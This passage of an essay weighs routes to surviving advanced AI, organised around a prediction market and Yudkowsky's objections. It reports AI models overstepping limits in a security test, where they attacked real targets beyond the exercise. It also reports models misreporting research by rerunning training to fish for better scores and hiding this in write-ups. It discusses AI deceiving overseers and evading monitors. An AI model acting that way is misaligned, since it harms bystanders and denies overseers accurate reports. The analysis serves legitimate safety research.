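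Under a mixed resolution, each answer pays in proportion to its share of the credit. If J received 60% and O 40%, a share in J would pay Ṁ0.60 and a share in O Ṁ0.40. The price of J would be its expected share of the credit, which can differ from the probability that it contributes. A price of 19% could mean a 19% chance that J is the whole reason, or a 38% chance that it is half of it. Yudkowsky's description doesn't include King's rule, and because King wrote "may", the person resolving the market could choose whether to apply it. The choice affects O most, since early AI that makes civilization saner would probably help with whatever solution came next.

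Yudkowsky settled one overlap between answers after a Manifold user called Elspeth pointed out that careful alignment work could produce the same outcome as E. He replied that E excludes such work, and Manifold added an AI-written summary of his reply to the market's description. The ruling implies that the cause of a good outcome decides which answer wins, even if two causes would lead to the same universe.

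One answer in the companion market, at 8% in July 2025, is hard to place under either E or J. In it, nobody properly solves alignment, but human values are simple enough for partial methods to instil them anyway. The AI also cares about other things, and satisfies human values because doing so takes few resources. Training is partly responsible for the good outcome, which suggests J, but the AI's goals are not the ones its makers intended, which suggests E. Yudkowsky ruled that E excludes careful work, but did not say how much help from failed or careless work it allows.

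The market could also resolve N/A, which cancels it and returns everyone's stakes. This would be the natural decision if people survived but the outcome wasn't okay, since every answer assumes that it was. Another Manifold market asks whether Yudkowsky's will resolve N/A, and it stood at 29% in September 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. The unchanged price probably means that few people are trading. The 29% is also not an estimate of the chance of extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to resolve either market.

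Even so, the chance of cancellation further reduces the reward for correcting prices. If the trader who expected Ṁ30 from Ṁ19 of J shares faces a 29% chance of a refund, they would get back about Ṁ27 on average. At 5% a year in other markets, the same Ṁ19 would grow to that amount in seven years.

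## The leading survival routes against Yudkowsky's objections and the evidence to late 2026

In all but one of the later copies of the market, traders put more than half the probability on four routes: alignment is easy (J and C), AI does the alignment work (M), takeoff is slow (I), or people delay AI and coordinate (A, B and O). Yudkowsky had argued against each of them in *AGI Ruin*. He extended the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

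Yudkowsky doubts that people can find working alignment methods in the time available and get them right on the first critical try. He doesn't call alignment impossible, and thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook of working methods from a hundred years in the future. His objections also don't assume that alignment has to be perfect. In *AGI Ruin*, he would settle for an AGI that performed some world-changing task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

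### Easy alignment

The case for J and C starts from how language models behave. Around 2015, many people who worried about AI expected it to be hard to build a general AI that acted on human values. Chatbots such as GPT-4 later followed instructions much as people intended. They also let people shut them down and didn't pursue long-term goals unless someone trained them to. One supporter argued online that this should make everyone noticeably more optimistic, though it didn't prove that the problem was solved.

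Critics replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had predicted this pattern in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, AI becomes safer as it becomes smarter, until the trend reverses. The AI may have been pretending all along, but the reversal doesn't require that. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can please the sponsor only in ordinary ways. Later it realizes that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better.

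Yudkowsky expects such a reversal because he thinks an AI's abilities carry over to new situations better than its goals do. Developers can train an AI only in situations where failure isn't fatal, so its good behaviour has to carry over to situations in which it could take control. A false belief makes an AI's predictions wrong, and training then corrects the belief. Nothing similar corrects a goal that fits every training example but differs from the intended one elsewhere. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, but they became clever enough to invent contraception. The 2025 book gives the similar example of sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies an evolved taste for energy-rich food while providing almost no energy. RLHF adds another problem, because human raters make systematic errors, and a model that learns their ratings perfectly learns the errors too.

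GPT-4 could barely pursue a task on its own. The supporter's best reply was to predict that within a few years models would become much better at this while remaining about as willing to accept correction. If that kept happening, the reversal Yudkowsky predicted would have to come ever later.

The record in 2026 is mixed at best. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

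The institute later replayed one scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Critics of easy alignment had long stressed this gap between knowing what people want and acting on it. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their restraint is hard to interpret.

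Anthropic still rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, though the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's previous assessment called it "very low". METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the new rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with it as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

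If the risk is low because models are weak, it will not stay low as they improve, so it is no evidence for J or C. The limitations section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale, which is close to Yudkowsky's objection.

The hacking incident is stronger evidence against J than against C. J needs an AI that is unfailingly nice, and there were failures in nine of 43 runs. C allows failures as long as developers find and fix them before the first critical try. The institute found these failures, and newer models made fewer attacks, which may be an early sign of a fix.

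### AI doing the alignment work

The attraction of M is that people would only have to check an AI's proposals, which is often easier than inventing them.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a helper no smarter than people would not solve alignment either, and that one much smarter than the best human researchers would have to be aligned before anyone could trust its solution. *AGI Ruin* also objects to relying on human judges to check an AI's proposals. If judges reward the proposals that impress them, an AI can score as well by being persuasive as by being right. An AI that understands its situation can also choose what the judges see. Yudkowsky thinks adding a second AI as a judge fails once the two AIs can bargain with each other.

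Supporters can reply that M could happen in steps, with people checking weak AIs that could then help supervise slightly stronger ones. Much alignment research also consists of experiments with measurable results, and people can often read the reasoning that a model writes as it works.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI of how far present models are from doing this kind of research. Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to each invent a better method of post-training, the further training a model receives after learning to predict text. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper by human researchers. Neither model had seen the paper.

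On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, so the figure fell to 15% at equal training times. Fable 5 achieved 2% (Owen 2026, full report), which is not a useful improvement.

Both models then overstated what they had done. They repeated almost identical training runs so that one would eventually score better by chance, and wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

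Supporters of M can take some comfort that the reviewers noticed the misleading reports, but the reviewers had a numerical score, a human result for comparison and a readable record of the models' reasoning. Yudkowsky's objection is about proposals for controlling a superintelligence, which would come with no such score because nobody could safely test them on one. The experiment shows that models already produce misleading research reports when the work is going badly, but it can't show whether people would catch a model that was better at deceiving them.

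AI judges may not be much help yet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans, a bias that would make them worse judges of alignment proposals.

### Slow takeoff

The best-known dispute about takeoff is between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped invent RLHF. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles in a single year. His main reason is that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, people will already have put a slightly worse one to profitable use.

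Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that he expected roughly normal economic growth until the moment everyone died. He argued that a small difference in design can have a large effect, since chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the human brain design but nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the world. An AI's strategy can also make the change sudden, because an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would expect to get caught, and would wait to act until it could hide everything. And regulation and habit would keep many useful inventions out of the economy until it was too late for them to show up in the growth figures.

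Christiano's side has a good answer to the chimpanzee example. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, while AI companies invest directly in usefulness and sell each improvement as it arrives. Yudkowsky still takes the example as proof that a modest change in design can hugely increase general ability, and thinks developers might come across such a change at any time. The main disagreement is over whether design changes affect ability, and ability affects the world, smoothly enough for earlier systems to provide fair warning.

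AI's contribution to AI research has so far grown in visible stages. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a model doing substantial development work from a fairly vague prompt. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Longer projects remained difficult. In June, METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

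In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

None of this refutes Yudkowsky, who expects people to be able to point to earlier and weaker systems whatever happens. Answer I also requires people to learn from each stage of gradual progress, and the evidence that they will is worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help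 other developers speed up. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions mean the rest of the world learns less from this stage than it could.

Forecasters still disagree about how fast AI will advance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Extra years would help the routes that depend on human effort but wouldn't settle the argument with Christiano, since a late takeoff could still be abrupt.

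### Delay and coordination

*AGI Ruin* dismisses the idea of simply deciding not to build AGI. It argues that rivals would catch up with any developer that held back, so only a severe worldwide halt to progress in both computer hardware and software would be enough. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose something close to that halt. Under their international treaty, nobody could own more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. Countries would also ban research into more powerful AI and be prepared to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

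Nothing in force in the United States in late 2026 comes close to this. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter discusses in *What's In A Name?* (2026), is a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors may find careless practices, but the companies have not promised to stop development at any level of capability.

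Some bills in the US Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three that would create a regulator able to block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to what Yudkowsky wants, because it would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, and an American law could not by itself stop developers elsewhere.

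Some people inside the industry support slowing down. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in DW11, 2026, *DW11's Shortform*). OpenAI's chief scientist signed, but at that point no chief executive had. The signatories asked for the means to slow AI down, which is a step before the halt that A requires.

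One argument for optimism about A and B is that accidents could change minds quickly. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) compares AI with airships, whose development ended after the Hindenburg disaster. It adds that the comparison may fail because small accidents are likely but rarely persuade anyone, and accidents large enough to persuade everyone are less likely. People also tend to blame human error, or some feature that developers can fix. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #78*), but no worldwide halt followed.

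Cappelen and colleagues point out that success on one survival route can make another less likely. Suppose a safeguard stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without the disaster there is no ban, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the safeguard and kills everyone. The paper doesn't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

O relies on early AI to improve human judgement. *AGI Ruin* mocks a version of this in which GPT-4 posts scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. Yudkowsky objects that such posts might be welcome but would not stop the next developer from destroying the world. In a better version, AI persuades governments to agree to a ban, and Cappelen and colleagues include this among their paths to a ban. It would meet the objection, but only if the AI arrived early enough and gave honest advice, and the misleading research reports in Epoch's experiment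 are a discouraging early sign about honesty.

### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues sort the ways of surviving into four stories, and give each a main obstacle:

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. But AI may help to improve AI, and millions of AIs at a human level could be dangerous without any superintelligence.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Every developer has an incentive to continue, and a ban has to last for thousands of years.
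- In alignment, powerful AI has no goal that would lead it to destroy people. Competition for resources and human attempts to control it may give it one anyway.
- In oversight, some powerful AIs are misaligned, but people reliably detect and disable them. Small risks add up over time: a 0.1% risk each year would leave only about a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years.

The list is tidier than Yudkowsky's and has a lower standard of success. Humanity would count as surviving if an AI ran the world but left people free to live as they liked, or if the AI had no interest in humans, whether or not it did anything valuable with the other galaxies. The list corresponds only roughly to the market's answers. G is a kind of technical plateau, A is a kind of ban, and J, C and M all belong under alignment. B combines two stories because it needs both a delay and a solution.

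The paper treats the stories as successive layers of protection. Humanity dies only if all four fail, so the chance of doom is the product of four numbers, each of which is the chance that a layer fails if the earlier ones have failed. The paper works through several imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
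| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates of each layer's chance of success differ by a factor of only nine. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is overconfident and that the chance of doom is at least 5%. Someone who gives the first two layers a combined 80% chance of saving humanity must give the last two a combined chance of more than 75%, if the first two fail, to put doom below 5%.

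The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs, which the paper offers as examples. Yudkowsky would dispute the higher numbers for alignment and oversight. He could also object to presenting survival as four separate chances, which resembles the long list of survival stories he warned about in his market. Using conditional chances partly addresses this objection, because a forecaster who thinks the layers would fail together can give the later ones very low numbers.

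The same model also helps in deciding which safeguard to credit. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a castaway to whom two companies each send a boat. The castaway can board only one, but either would have been enough for a rescue.

The following illustration is the author's own. Suppose four safeguards come into play one after another, and each works half the time. The chance of doom is then 1/16, as for the moderate optimist, and the chance of survival is 15/16. The first safeguard saves humanity in half of all cases, which is 8/15 of the cases in which people survive. The second saves humanity in 4/15 of those cases, the third in 2/15 and the last in 1/15, although all four are equally reliable.

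Credit depends on the order of the safeguards as well as their strength. If the last one worked 90% of the time and each of the others still worked half the time, the last would get the credit in about 11% of the cases where humanity survives, compared with 51% for the weaker first safeguard. A ban that held would therefore get all the credit, and nobody would find out whether alignment would have been easy.
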